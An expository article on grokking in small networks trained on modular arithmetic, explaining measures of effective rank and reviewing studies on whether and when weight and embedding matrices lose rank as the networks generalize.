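# Rank minimization of weights and embeddings during grokking

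## Grokking and how the rank of a weight matrix is measured

In grokking, a neural network fits its training examples early but does little better than guessing on unseen ones. It starts getting the unseen examples right only after a long stretch of further training with little apparent change. The network consists mostly of matrices, which are rectangular tables of adjustable numbers called weights, and these often change around the time the network starts to generalize. An untrained matrix acts with comparable strength along a hundred or so independent directions, but after grokking, a dozen of them may carry nearly all of its strength. This change is described as a fall in effective rank because the matrix's rank in the textbook sense hardly ever changes.

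### Filling in an addition table

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the phenomenon in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to complete the tables of operations on a finite set of symbols. The usual task since then is modular addition, which adds numbers the way a clock adds hours. With a modulus of 97, the numbers run from 0 to 96, and 60 plus 50 is 110, which wraps round to 13. The complete table has 97 × 97 = 9,409 cells. The experimenter picks a random fraction of the cells as the training set and holds back the rest as the test set, which the network must fill in. Blind guessing scores about 1%, and the network sees each number only as a bare symbol, with nothing to mark 14 as the neighbour of 13.

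The delay was most extreme in one run on division modulo 97, with half the table used for training. Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, but test accuracy barely moved until about 100,000 steps and took close to a million to catch up. Power and colleagues had turned off weight decay (a steady shrinking of all the weights) for that run to show how late generalization can begin, so the curve is not typical. Most work on rank follows the training setup that Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained on 30% of the table for addition modulo 113 with strong weight decay, and test accuracy rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

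Grokking depends strongly on the size of the training set. Power and colleagues found that when the network trains on a large share of the table, training and test accuracy tend to rise together, with little or no grokking. With a small share, generalization takes much longer. On a table of permutations of five objects, when training used about 25–30% of the data, each percentage point less raised the median time to generalization by 40–50%. On some tables the network never generalized. For $x^3+xy^2+y$ modulo 97, it only memorized, even when trained on 95% of the cells. Such runs are useful because any change in the weights that occurs in them cannot be specific to generalization.

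The memorization step is the first step at which the network fits nearly all its training data. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, define this as 99% training accuracy. The grokking onset is the first step at which test accuracy reaches a threshold, but papers use different thresholds. Mehendale and Chopra use 95%, Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, uses 90%, and Power and colleagues measured the time to reach 99%. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, average test accuracy rose from 82% to 97% over the last 500 steps before the onset, so a 90% threshold would put the onset within those 500 steps. A claim that the rank falls a few hundred steps before or after the onset therefore depends on the threshold used.

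It is still unclear how the fall in rank relates to generalization. It could help cause generalization, in which case pushing a network toward low rank should make it grok sooner. It could be part of the same change that raises test accuracy. Or it could follow after the network has already learned the right answers. *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights* (Yunis, Patel and colleagues, 2024) reported that validation loss (the error on held-out examples) drops at the same time as low-rank weights appear. Truong disputes this timing and finds that the embedding compresses well after the onset of grokking. Mehendale and Chopra call the compression a signature of grokking but deny that it is the cause. Much of the evidence on timing, and on the effects of forcing the rank down, comes from 2026 preprints that have one or two authors and use very small networks. Other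 groups have had little time to check it.

### The two usual networks

The simpler network is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP: one matrix, then a simple nonlinear function of each resulting number, then another matrix. In Mehendale and Chopra's version the input is a list of 194 zeros and ones, 97 places for each of the two numbers, with a single 1 in each half. The output is

$$f(x)=\tfrac{1}{128}\,W_2\,\phi\!\left(W_1x/\sqrt{194}\right),\qquad \phi(z)=z^2,$$

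which gives 97 scores, one for each possible answer, and the largest score is the network's answer. Training pushes the scores toward 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others, with the mean squared error as the loss. Other MLPs begin with an embedding, a learned matrix that assigns a vector to each input token. Truong's does, on addition and multiplication modulo 59.

The other network is a one-layer transformer, whose design Mehendale and Chopra took from Nanda and colleagues. It takes three tokens as input: the first number, the second number and an equals sign. The embedding turns each token into a vector of 128 numbers. A mechanism called attention then copies information from the positions of the two numbers to that of the equals sign, a small MLP block transforms the result, and an unembedding matrix converts it into scores. The nonlinear function in the MLP block is the ReLU,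 which replaces negative numbers with zero. The loss is cross-entropy, which falls as the correct answer's score rises relative to the others.

| Network | Matrix | Size | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | $W_1$ | 128 × 194 | from the two input symbols to 128 hidden units |
| MLP | $W_2$ | 97 × 128 | from hidden units to scores |
| Transformer | $W_E$ | 97 × 128 | embedding: one row per number |
| Transformer | $W_Q, W_K, W_V$ | 128 × 32 in each of 4 heads | attention: where to read, and what to copy |
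| Transformer | $W_O$ | 128 × 128 | attention output |
| Transformer | $W_{\rm in}$ | 128 × 512 | into the MLP block |
| Transformer | $W_{\rm out}$ | 512 × 128 | out of the MLP block |
| Transformer | $W_U$ | 128 × 98 | unembedding: scores |

The sizes come from Mehendale and Chopra, who leave the equals sign's row out of $W_E$. They trained the MLP on 35% of the addition table (3,293 cells) and the transformer on 30% (2,822 cells).

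The transformer is better suited than the MLP to questions of timing. Every transformer that grokked had memorized its training cells within 250 steps, and the onset then came between steps 6,500 and 21,000, depending on the random starting weights. This gap makes it easy to tell whether an event follows memorization or the onset. The distinction is harder to make in the MLP. Its training accuracy was about 98% at step 8,000, when test accuracy was still under 5%, but it did not get the last training cells right until test accuracy was already climbing toward an onset near step 12,600.

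Both networks learn by a method called AdamW. At each step it computes the gradient of the loss, the direction in which small changes to the weights would raise the error fastest, and moves each weight $w$ the other way:

$$w\;\leftarrow\;(1-\eta\lambda)\,w\;-\;\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}.$$

Here $\hat m$ is a running average of that weight's recent gradients, and $\hat v$ is a running average of their squares. The division evens out the step sizes between weights with large and small gradients. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the overall step size, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The factor $(1-\eta\lambda)$ is weight decay, which shrinks every weight by the same fraction at every step, whatever the gradient.

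With the transformer's settings, $\eta=0.001$ and $\lambda=1$, the factor is 0.999 per step, and Mehendale and Chopra point out that only 2% of the initial weights is left by step 4,000. Their MLP has $\lambda=0.01$, so the factor is 0.99999 and decay alone removes about 4% over the same 4,000 steps. The two networks therefore have very different amounts of decay as well as different architectures.

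### Singular values and exact rank

A matrix takes in a vector and puts out another. Feed it all the vectors of length one, which form a sphere, and the outputs form a stretched and possibly flattened ball, an ellipsoid. The singular values are the half-lengths of its axes, in other words the factors by which the matrix stretches its principal directions, and the convention is to list them from largest to smallest. The singular value decomposition writes the matrix as a sum with one term per direction:

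$$W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top},\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge 0.$$

The $v_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the input space, the $u_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the output space, and $W$ sends $v_i$ to $\sigma_i u_i$. The squares of the singular values add up to the sum of the squares of all the matrix's entries, so each $\sigma_i^2$ is the part of that total that comes from direction $i$. Truncation keeps only the terms with the $k$ largest singular values, which gives the closest matrix of rank $k$ to the original.

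The exact rank is the number of nonzero singular values. It cannot exceed the smaller dimension of the matrix, so $W_{\rm in}$ has rank at most 128 and $W_E$ at most 97. Exact rank is nearly useless for tracking a network during training. A matrix of random numbers has full rank with probability one, because a singular value is exactly zero only if the entries satisfy an exact relation. Training does not produce exact zeros either, because gradient steps change the weights by arbitrary amounts and weight decay repeatedly multiplies them by 0.999, which shrinks them without reaching zero. A singular value that has shrunk by a factor of a million still adds one to the exact rank. Software that reports a "rank" for such a matrix counts the singular values above a tolerance, so the result depends on the tolerance.

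Low rank is interesting for generalization because a low-rank matrix is in one sense simpler. A matrix with $m$ rows, $n$ columns and rank $k$ has only $k(m+n-k)$ free numbers. $W_{\rm in}$ has 65,536 entries but only 8,151 free numbers at rank 13, and one might expect a network with fewer free numbers to have less room to store answers one by one and to rely more on a rule. Yunis and colleagues make a similar appeal to Occam's razor. The counting argument is weaker than it sounds, however, because 8,151 free numbers in a single matrix are still plenty for a list of 2,822 answers. Yunis and colleagues also concede that they have no precise account of how low rank relates to generalization and that high-rank solutions might generalize too.

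### Effective rank and its relatives

What one wants is a count that goes down as the strength of the matrix concentrates, without waiting for anything to hit zero. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, supplied one in 2007 for signal processing, where engineers needed to tune parameters until a matrix became rank-deficient and could not run gradient descent on a whole number. Their recipe has two steps. Divide each singular value by the sum of all of them, which gives shares that add up to one:

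$$p_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j}.$$

Then take the entropy of the shares, a standard measure of how evenly something is spread, and exponentiate it:

$$\mathrm{erank}(W)=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big).$$

If $k$ singular values are equal and the rest are zero, each nonzero share is $1/k$, the entropy is $\ln k$ and the effective rank is $k$. Otherwise the effective rank lies strictly between 1 and the exact rank, and it need not be an integer. Roy and Vetterli also proved that rotating the matrix doesn't change its effective rank, which is convenient for neural networks because two networks can hold the same structure in differently oriented coordinates.

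Their example is a 4 × 4 matrix with a correlation parameter $\rho$. At $\rho=0$ both the exact and the effective rank are 4. As $\rho$ rises toward 1, the rows become more similar, and at $\rho=0.9$ their formula gives an effective rank of about 1.5, while the exact rank is still 4. A random matrix of the size used in grokking has an effective rank close to the maximum. Mehendale and Chopra's $W_1$, for example, has 128 singular values and an effective rank of 114.6 before training. This is below 128 because the singular values of a random matrix are not all equal.

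Three other measures turn up in the grokking literature. They all start from the squared singular values and so from the shares

$$q_i=\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}.$$

The squared variant of effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the $q_i$. Truong uses this version for continuity with earlier work on grokking, and notes that it differs from the 2007 definition. Roy and Vetterli had already noted that the basic properties of effective rank hold, with minor modifications, under other normalizations. The participation ratio is the square of the sum of the $\sigma_i^2$ divided by the sum of the $\sigma_i^4$. The stable rank is the sum of the $\sigma_i^2$ divided by the largest of them.

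Take a matrix with eight singular values: 4, 4 and six of 0.5. Two directions clearly dominate and six are weak.

| Measure | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | number of $\sigma_i>0$ | 8 |
| Effective rank | $\exp(-\sum p_i\ln p_i)$ | 4.8 |
| Squared variant | $\exp(-\sum q_i\ln q_i)$ | 2.5 |
| Participation ratio | $(\sum\sigma_i^2)^2/\sum\sigma_i^4$ | 2.2 |
| Stable rank | $\sum\sigma_i^2/\sigma_1^2$ | 2.1 |

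For the effective rank, the singular values sum to 11. Each large one has a share of 4/11, or 0.364, and each small one has a share of 0.5/11, or 0.045. The two large shares contribute 0.736 to the entropy and the six small ones contribute 0.843, for a total of 1.579, and $e^{1.579}$ is 4.8. The six weak directions account for more than half of the entropy but only 27% of the sum. The squared singular values are 16, 16 and six of 0.25, which total 33.5, and the weak directions account for only 4.5% of that total. The stable rank is 33.5/16 = 2.1, and the participation ratio is $33.5^2$ divided by 512.4, or 2.2.

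For every matrix, the effective rank is at least as large as its squared variant, which is at least as large as the stable rank. All three are equal when the nonzero singular values are equal. The gaps between them can be far larger than in the example. Suppose a matrix has 128 singular values, ten equal to 1 and the other 118 equal to 0.05. Its effective rank is 48, its squared variant is 12 and its stable rank is 10. One paper could correctly report an "effective rank" of 48 for this matrix and another could correctly report 12, because both versions go by that name. Matrices tend to have many small singular values like these partway through training, which is when people are most interested in the rank, so the choice of version matters most then.

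In real training runs, the measures tend to move in the same direction but by different amounts. Truong compared three of them on the embedding of an MLP that learned modular addition, dividing each measure's value at the onset of grokking by the lower value at which it finally settled. The ratio was 2.5–2.6 for the squared effective rank, 2.2 for the participation ratio and 1.4–1.7 for the stable rank. In the one setting where the effective rank showed no such drop, the other two showed none either. This suggests that a substantial fall will show up whichever measure is used, but that percentages from papers using different measures should not be compared directly.

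Yunis and colleagues cite Roy and Vetterli but use "effective rank" to mean the entropy itself, without the exponential, and they plot that entropy divided by the exact rank of the matrix. For the eight singular values above, this gives 1.579/8, or about 0.20. The result is easy to mistake for a fraction of full rank, but its highest possible value, reached when the spectrum is perfectly flat, is only $\ln R/R$ for a matrix of rank $R$. That is 0.26 for rank 8 and 0.038 for rank 128. The logarithm also makes changes look smaller. When Roy and Vetterli's effective rank halves from 100 to 50, the entropy falls by only 15%, from 4.6 to 3.9. The plots are still a good guide to whether the rank of a matrix rises or falls, but converting their values to a number of directions requires multiplying by $R$ and exponentiating.

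Some papers plot an inverse instead. Mehendale and Chopra track, among other quantities, a spectral inverse participation ratio. This is the sum of the fourth powers of the normalized singular values, and it rises as the spectrum concentrates. If the normalization makes the squares sum to one, it equals one over the participation ratio.

None of these measures depends on the overall scale of the matrix. Multiplying $W$ by a nonzero constant $c$ multiplies every singular value by $|c|$, which cancels in the shares $p_i$ and $q_i$, and $c^2$ cancels between the numerator and denominator of the stable rank. If the singular values are divided by 10, giving two of 0.4 and six of 0.05, every entry in the table of values stays the same, but the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values, falls from 11 to 1.1. Shrinking every entry of a matrix by the same fraction therefore doesn't change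 its effective rank, so weight decay can lower the rank only in combination with gradients that rebuild some directions and let others shrink.

Scale invariance also means that effective rank can fall either because the weak singular values shrink or because the strong ones grow. If a matrix has two singular values of 4 and six of 0.5, halving the six weak ones lowers the effective rank from 4.8 to 3.7, and doubling the two strong ones instead has the same effect. When the weak values shrink, the network is losing something, perhaps the remains of what it memorized, whereas when only the strong values grow, it loses nothing and a structure already present gets stronger. The late decline in Mehendale and Chopra's MLP is mostly of the second kind, with the leading directions growing while the trailing ones keep their size. Telling the two apart requires reporting the singular values, or at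 least the norm of the matrix, alongside the effective rank.

The exact rank of a product of matrices cannot exceed the rank of either factor, but its effective rank can exceed the effective rank of both. For example, a matrix that stretches two directions by 10 and 1 has an effective rank of 1.4, as does one that stretches the same directions by 1 and 10. Their product stretches both directions by 10 and has an effective rank of 2. Weak directions in one layer can therefore matter if the next layer amplifies them. A low effective rank shows that the spectrum is concentrated, but as Truong also notes, it does not justify deleting the small singular values, because the network may still need those directions.

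### Weights, activations and the path of training

The rank discussed so far is that of a weight matrix at one moment of training. Grokking papers also describe the hidden activations and the training trajectory as low-dimensional, sometimes in the same terms, but these are different objects.

Even among weights, it matters which matrix is measured. The embedding $W_E$ is a weight matrix, but its rows are also 97 points in a 128-dimensional space, one for each number, and many authors study how those points are arranged. Truong's results are mainly about the embedding, while Mehendale and Chopra's main timing result is about $W_{\rm in}$. The two matrices can behave differently. Truong cites an experiment by AlQuabeh and colleagues, with weak weight decay, in which the rank of the embedding stayed largely stable while the first-layer matrix, and the product of the two, compressed. Truong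 calls the discrepancy with his own shrinking embeddings an open question.

Activations are the numbers that appear inside the network when it processes an input. Running every pair in the addition table through the transformer and recording the 512 ReLU outputs each time gives a cloud of 9,409 points in 512 dimensions. The number of dimensions the cloud fills is its effective dimensionality. Del Giudice (2020), a tutorial with examples from personality psychology, defines this as the number of perpendicular dimensions with equal variance that would be equivalent to the actual variables, given how they correlate. It is usually computed from the covariance matrix, whose eigenvalues are the variances along the cloud's principal axes, and a common measure is the participation ratio of those eigenvalues. Computing the covariance subtracts the average point first. A large component shared by all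 the points therefore dominates the singular values of the raw data matrix but is absent from the covariance, so the same formula can give different answers for the same points, depending on which matrix is used.

The dimension of the activations depends on the inputs and the nonlinearity as well as on the weights. A full-rank $W_{\rm in}$ produces low-dimensional outputs if its input vectors lie in a plane. The ReLU, in contrast, can raise the dimension. If the input vectors are points on a circle, which is close to how networks that solve modular addition arrange the numbers, they lie in two dimensions. Each ReLU unit replaces the negative half of its own input by zero, and if 512 units do this at many different angles, the outputs no longer fit in any plane. A matrix of rank two can therefore lead to activations of much higher dimension. In the finished transformers of Mehendale and Chopra,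 13 of the 128 directions of $W_{\rm in}$ were enough on average to keep 99% of test accuracy, and the activations after the ReLU needed about 17 of 512. These two numbers are close, but they need not be in general.

The trajectory is the path the weights trace during training. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, saved the attention matrices of a two-layer transformer every 100 steps, subtracted the starting values, and flattened each 128 × 128 matrix of changes into a row of 16,384 numbers. These rows form a new matrix with one row per saved step. Principal component analysis, which is a singular value decomposition of this matrix after subtracting the average row, shows how many directions the path uses. In the runs that grokked, a single component accounted for 68–83% of the variance. Runs without weight decay also had moderately high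 values, and any path that drifts steadily will look fairly one-dimensional in this analysis, so the important comparison is with a random walk. The grokking runs were 5 to 20 standard deviations above it.

Xu calls this a rank-1 trajectory, where "rank" refers to the dimension of the path the weights follow, not the rank of the weight matrix. If the weights move in a straight line, $W_t=W_0+tD$, where $D$ is a full-rank matrix, the trajectory is one-dimensional, but every $W_t$ along it may have full rank with a nearly flat spectrum. The trajectory can also span many dimensions while the weight matrix has rank one at every moment, if the direction of that matrix keeps changing.

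The trajectory measure can also be restricted to the most recent updates. Xu (2026), in *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in*, trained an MLP with 2,048 hidden units on addition modulo 71 and computed the spectrum of the last 20 changes to its first-layer matrix. When the hidden units squared their inputs, the updates collapsed onto two directions shortly after test accuracy reached 99%. The ratio of the second eigenvalue to the third rose to about 300, compared with 1.3 in runs without weight decay, which did not grok. Xu's detector for this rise triggered in all 15 runs that grokked. With ReLU units, the network still grokked, reaching 99% test accuracy at a median of 530 epochs, but a single direction dominated the updates throughout and the detector triggered in none of the 15 runs.

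## The first evidence that rank falls as networks generalize

Yunis and colleagues say they were the first to look explicitly for a link between grokking and the rank of the weights. Earlier explanations of grokking had involved other changes, such as a smaller weight norm, a sparser set of active units or simpler decision boundaries. Theoretical papers had tied weight decay to low rank and low rank to generalization. Because weight decay also matters for grokking, Yunis and colleagues checked whether weight decay, low rank and generalization occur together in grokking. They used the one-layer transformer and modular addition task of Nanda and colleagues, but with fixed position codes instead of learned ones, and computed the singular values of every weight matrix throughout training. They averaged the curves over three random starts in each setting.

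### Alignment between layers

Besides the rank of each matrix, they tracked whether neighbouring matrices work along the same directions. A matrix $W=\sum_j\sigma_j u_jv_j^{\top}$ produces output along the directions $u_j$, and the next matrix $W'$ responds to input along its own directions $v'_k$. The alignment between output direction $j$ and input direction $k$ at training step $t$ is

$$A_{jk}(t)=|\langle u_j(t),\,v'_k(t)\rangle|,$$

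which is 1 if the two lie on the same line and 0 if they are perpendicular. Yunis and colleagues plot the diagonal entries $A_{jj}$ for the first 100 directions, so they compare the strongest output direction with the strongest input direction, the second with the second, and so on. In the transformer, the two matrices are the embedding and the first attention matrix.

Alignment between two layers affects the effective rank of their product. Take two matrices that each stretch one direction by 10 and another by 1. If the strong direction of each meets the weak direction of the other, the product stretches both directions by 10, so its spectrum is flat. If the two strong directions line up, the product stretches one direction by 100 and the other by 1, and its effective rank is 1.06, compared with 1.4 for each matrix alone.

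The measure comes from the theory of deep linear networks, which are chains of matrices with no nonlinear function between them. Theorists often assume that such a network starts out "balanced", meaning that

$$W'^{\top}W'=WW^{\top}.$$

Substituting the singular value decompositions turns the left side into $V'\Sigma'^2V'^{\top}$ and the right side into $U\Sigma^2U^{\top}$. These are two eigendecompositions of the same symmetric matrix. If its eigenvalues are all different, its eigenvectors are unique up to sign, so $u_j=\pm v'_j$ and every $A_{jj}$ equals 1. The singular values of the product then follow a solvable equation in which the larger ones grow faster.

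An ordinary network starts from random weights, which do not satisfy this condition. Two random directions in 128 dimensions have an alignment of only about 0.07 on average, so any strong alignment in the trained transformer must have developed during training. The diagonal entries can also understate the alignment. If two singular values of a matrix are nearly equal, a small change in the weights can rotate their singular vectors into each other, which lowers the diagonal entries even though the corresponding singular vectors of the two layers still span the same plane.

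### Four settings

Yunis and colleagues varied the share of the addition table used for training and the weight decay.

| Training share | Weight decay | Validation loss | Effective rank | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | none | no drop within the training budget | no low-rank solution | does not develop |
| 30% | 1.0 | sudden drop long after memorization | falls at the time of the drop | starts early in the middle of the list and moves to the top |
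| 70% | none | falls gradually | falls, much as with 90% of the data | stronger among the top directions |
| 90% | none | falls along with the effective rank | heads toward low rank from the start of training | stronger among the top directions |

The two settings with 30% of the data differ only in weight decay. The network trained with decay grokked and its weights became low-rank, but neither happened without decay before training stopped. One or both might have happened with longer training, since the division run of Power and colleagues, also without weight decay, took close to a million steps to generalize.

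In the grokking runs, alignment developed gradually, while the validation loss dropped suddenly. Alignment began early in training between directions in the middle of the ranking, then moved up to the strongest ones. For example, a direction shared by both matrices might start out as the fortieth strongest in each and gradually overtake those above it. Yunis and colleagues conclude that the final low-rank solution emerges gradually from the middle ranks. If they are right, the solution was already forming while the validation loss was still high, and the drop came late in this slower process. They do not give the step at which alignment begins.

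The 70% setting uses hyperparameters from Thilak and colleagues, who in 2022 reported a form of grokking without weight decay and linked it to oscillations in the loss. Thilak and colleagues had used a two-layer transformer, but Yunis and colleagues kept their one-layer model and trained it on addition modulo 97. Generalization came gradually, and they attribute the more dramatic look of the original curves to a logarithmic time axis. On a plot of steps 1 to 100,000, a rise that starts at step 10,000 and lasts to the end takes up nine tenths of a linear axis but only a fifth of a logarithmic one.

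With 90% of the data, the network generalized and moved toward low rank without weight decay, so decay is not necessary for the two to occur together. This network also had a much higher weight norm than the grokked network, which complicates the idea that a small norm is what matters. Most of the grokked network's singular values were close to zero, while the network trained on 90% of the data had many above 1 and a larger maximum. Yet both networks generalized and had concentrated spectra. Yunis and colleagues explain that strong weight decay removes the small singular values, which otherwise remain. In the 90% runs, the spectrum must therefore have concentrated mainly because the leading directions grew.

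All four settings are consistent with generalizing networks having lower rank, but they are not four independent tests of this. The two 30% settings differ in weight decay, which could have lowered the rank and improved generalization separately. The 30% and 90% settings without decay differ in the amount of data, which could have done the same. The 70% setting differs from the others in several ways at once.

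### How precisely the two events coincide

Yunis and colleagues write that the fall in validation loss "coincides precisely" with the first appearance of low-rank weights. They base this on curves plotted side by side. They don't report a lag in steps or define when low rank begins, for example by setting a threshold for effective rank. A lag of several hundred steps would be hard to see in such a plot. Mehendale and Chopra later measured a delay of about 900 steps in their transformers, which would take up less than 4% of the width of a plot of a 25,000-step run.

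Averaging across runs makes the comparison less exact. Yunis and colleagues note that the time of generalization varied considerably between their three random starts. If three networks generalized abruptly at steps 8,000, 10,000 and 13,000, their average loss would fall in stages over 5,000 steps, and their average rank would fall in much the same way. The two averaged curves would look closely matched even if the rank in each run fell a few hundred steps after the loss.

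Plotting the entropy instead of its exponential can also make a compression appear to start later than it did, because the first part barely shows. A fall from 100 directions to 90 lowers the entropy by 0.11, while a fall from 20 to 10 lowers it by 0.69. The singular values do not have this problem, but Yunis and colleagues plot them for only one of the transformer's matrices, the first attention matrix. Their text also refers to validation loss where the plotted curve is labelled as error, and the two need not fall at the same step.

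The experiment shows that the rank falls at roughly the same stage of training as the loss, although both could have changed at many other times in the run. The low rank of the finished network was less surprising, because Nanda and colleagues had already shown that the transformer solves modular addition with a few periodic waves. Yunis and colleagues acknowledge that low-rank weights follow directly from such a solution. They added evidence of when the rank falls, and a measurement that requires no knowledge of what the network has learned.

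### The 2026 version

Yunis's doctoral thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), includes a revised account of the same work. Its main figure for modular addition shows a single random start, because the starts converge at different times, and an appendix gives the three-run average. This removes the averaging problem from the main comparison. Yunis again concludes from the curves that the drop in loss coincides precisely with the onset of low rank.

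In the thesis, Yunis also trained a 12-layer MLP to recognize handwritten digits, in a setup where Fan and colleagues (2024) had observed grokking. The effective rank of the layers fell as the validation error fell, much as in the transformer. This is useful evidence because the network does no arithmetic, so its low rank cannot come from the periodic solution to modular addition, and because nobody has reverse-engineered what it computes. However, alignment between its first two layers did not move up from the middle of the ranking, so the way alignment changed in the transformer is not a general feature of grokking.

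Alignment between layers is even weaker in larger networks. Yunis and colleagues also trained two image networks, a speech recognizer and a 12-layer language model with ordinary settings. Their layers were not aligned at the start, and only a weak alignment among the top directions appeared during training before fading. Very strong weight decay produced tight alignment in the language model but not in the other three. Yunis and colleagues take these results as a sign that low rank arises through a different mechanism in practical networks than in linear theory.

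The thesis presents the full alignment matrix as well as its diagonal. Most of the signal lies on the diagonal, so the earlier plots did not overlook strong matches between directions of different rank.

Yunis also proposes that in grokking, the network first memorizes its training data, and then weight decay's pressure toward low rank pushes it to generalize. The runs do not test this causal claim. They show only that rank falls as the network generalizes. Weight decay also shrinks the norm of the weights, so when a network groks only with weight decay, either the lower rank or the smaller norm could be the cause.

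### Which matrix compresses

Yunis and colleagues describe low-rank solutions appearing in all the weight matrices at once, but an experiment with an MLP gave a different result for the embedding. Truong contrasts this experiment with his own shrinking embeddings. It comes from *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer*, in which AlquBoj, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) studied why embeddings delay generalization. When they gave an MLP the two numbers as plain numerical values, it learned modular addition without a delay but failed to generalize on multiplication. When they added an embedding layer before the MLP, it learned both after a delay.

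Their network receives four tokens: the first number, the operation sign, the second number and the equals sign. An embedding matrix $E$ turns each token into a vector of 128 numbers. The first layer multiplies the four concatenated vectors by a matrix $W$ and applies a ReLU, and the second layer produces the 97 scores. They trained the network in small batches with Adam and a weight decay of 0.001.

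That coefficient is a thousandth of the 1.0 used in the transformer runs, but the two are not on the same scale. AdamW shrinks each weight directly, whereas standard Adam adds the decay term to the gradient and then rescales the sum.

AlquBoj and colleagues tracked the rank of $E$, $W$ and the product $EW$. They do not define "rank" in the text, so only the direction of each change is informative. The rank of the embedding $E$ stayed largely stable. The rank of $W$ dropped early, while the training loss was falling, then levelled off, and fell again when grokking occurred. The rank of $EW$ fell in all three configurations they compared: the standard one, one with a weight decay of 0.005, and one with a higher learning rate for the embedding than for the rest of the network. It kept changing after the network had generalized only in the last configuration. They concluded that rank alone does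 not capture the onset of grokking.

The rank of $W$ dropped early, while the network was learning its training examples and before it could answer the others. The fall in the rank of this one matrix, measured only up to the plateau, would therefore have been a misleading sign of generalization.

The embedding and the product can behave so differently because the network uses $E$ only through $W$. Take any invertible matrix $M$, and replace $E$ by $EM$ and every 128-row block of $W$, one for each token position, by $M^{-1}$ times that block. Each product is unchanged:

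$$(EM)(M^{-1}W)=EW.$$

The network gives exactly the same answers, but the singular values of $E$ and $W$ can be very different. For example, if $E$ stretches two directions by 10 and 1, a suitable $M$ makes it stretch both by 1. This raises the effective rank of $E$ from 1.4 to 2, and $W$ changes to compensate. The answers therefore constrain the product much more than either factor.

Weight decay removes much of this freedom. For a single pair of factors with a fixed product, the sum of their squared entries is smallest when both factors have the same singular values, equal to the square roots of the product's singular values. Strong decay pushes the factors toward this even split, so compression in the product should also appear in the embedding. Weak decay does this slowly, so the embedding can keep a spectrum close to its initial one. This may partly explain why AlquBoj and colleagues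 saw a stable embedding while Truong saw a shrinking one.

Even matrices that appear to correspond may have different functions. The MLP of Mehendale and Chopra has no separate embedding, and each number selects a column of $W_1$. AlquBoj and colleagues point out that a first layer of this kind works as a learned embedding. $W_1$ therefore corresponds more closely to the product $EW$ in their network than to $W$.

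| Source | Network | Matrix | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yunis and colleagues | transformer, weight decay 1.0 | all weight matrices | falls as the validation loss drops |
| AlquBoj and colleagues | MLP with embedding, weight decay 0.001 | embedding $E$ | largely stable |
| AlquBoj and colleagues | same MLP | first layer $W$ | falls during memorization and again at grokking |
| AlquBoj and colleagues | same MLP | product $EW$ | falls |
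| Truong | MLP with embedding | embedding | falls after the grokking onset |
| Mehendale and Chopra | transformer, weight decay 1.0 | $W_{\rm in}$ | falls by about 60% |
| Mehendale and Chopra | MLP without embedding, weight decay 0.01 | $W_1$ | falls by about 10% |

The rank falls during grokking in some rows of this table but not in others. Even within one task and one research group, the fall ranges from about 10% to about 60%, depending on the network and the matrix. Averaging over all the matrices of a network would not help much, because a large fall in one could hide a constant rank in another. Researchers need to name the matrix when they make a claim about rank, and they should also give the weight decay if the claim is about an embedding or a first layer.

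### What the timing leaves open

A fall in rank at about the time of generalization also comes after memorization, and Mehendale and Chopra argue that timing alone cannot show which of the two it is tied to. Memorization could plausibly lower the rank even if the network never generalizes. Once the network fits its training examples, the loss is close to zero and the gradients are small, but weight decay keeps shrinking the weights, so any direction that the gradients no longer rebuild fades away. Part of the fall seems to happen this way, since Mehendale and Chopra's transformers that memorized without grokking still lost 15–23% of the effective rank of $W_{\rm in}$.

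Falling rank is also common in networks that never grok. Yunis and colleagues found that the effective rank of almost every matrix declined over training in larger image, speech and language networks, even though these networks did not move suddenly from memorization to generalization. They did generalize, which is consistent with a link between falling rank and generalization. But since rank usually falls when training succeeds, its decline is weak evidence about what triggers grokking. The comparison with networks trained on random labels is more informative, because those networks can only memorize and their weights stay at a higher rank.

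The curves of Yunis and colleagues could mean that low rank helps a network generalize, or that weight decay causes both the generalization, by removing what the network memorized, and the low rank, by shrinking unused directions. Their grokking runs varied the weight decay and the amount of data, which changed the rank along with everything else these settings affect. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter has to limit the rank of a chosen matrix directly while keeping the data and the weight decay fixed.

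## How many directions the learned solution uses

Limiting the rank of a matrix is a fair test only if the limit is high enough to represent the solution, so an experimenter first needs to know how many directions the solution uses. For modular addition, researchers can predict this number and check it, because they know the algorithm that the networks learn.

### Addition as rotation

The periodic waves that Nanda and colleagues found in the trained transformer turn modular addition into rotation around a circle. For a whole number $k$, called the frequency, each number $n$ sits at the angle $\omega n$, where $\omega=2\pi k/97$. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. With $k=1$, 60 sits at 222.68° and 50 at 185.57°. Their sum is 408.25°, a full turn plus 48.25°, which is the angle of 13, the correct answer. Adding 97 to a number leaves its position on the circle unchanged, so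 the rotation gives the sum modulo 97.

The network handles these angles through their cosines and sines. The embedding supplies $\cos\omega a$, $\sin\omega a$, $\cos\omega b$ and $\sin\omega b$, and products of these give the cosine and sine of the sum:

$$\cos\omega(a+b)=\cos\omega a\cos\omega b-\sin\omega a\sin\omega b,$$
$$\sin\omega(a+b)=\sin\omega a\cos\omega b+\cos\omega a\sin\omega b.$$

To score a candidate answer $c$, the network combines the results with the cosine and sine of the candidate's own angle:

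$$\cos\omega(a+b-c)=\cos\omega(a+b)\cos\omega c+\sin\omega(a+b)\sin\omega c.$$

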